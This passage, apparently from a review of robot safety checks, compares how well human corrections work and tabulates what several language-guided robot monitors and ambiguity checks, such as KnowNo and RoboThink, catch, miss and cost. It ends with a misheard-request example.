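All these guarantees assume that the human gives the right answer. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports that when eight people took over a simulated robot, their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. Choosing between two bowls is easier than steering an arm, so answers to questions are probably more reliable than these corrections.

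### What each check catches and costs

No experiment compares these checks on the same tasks, but their designs imply different blind spots.

| Check | Can catch | Can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboThink's goal check | A request the policy misheard or misread | A request the monitor also misheard | About 8 seconds per call |
| RoboThink's motion feedback | Steady drift | Missing skills | Feedback training; harm from false alarms |
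| MIRA's screening | Uncertain or inconsistent advice | Advice that is consistently wrong | Sometimes several samples per suggestion |
| KnowNo | An ambiguous instruction | A clear but wrong instruction; a failed movement | Labelled examples and frequent questions |
| Yuan and colleagues' method | Ambiguity; a policy that cannot do the task | Wrongly predicted outcomes | Imagining ten plans per decision; human help |

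If a robot mishears "milk" as "cream cheese", the instruction it hears is still clear, so KnowNo would probably keep only one option and fetch the cream cheese without asking. RoboThink can catch the error only because its monitor has a separate, correct record of the request. A robot with a single microphone has no such record, so to catch the error it would have to repeat the request back to the user before moving.
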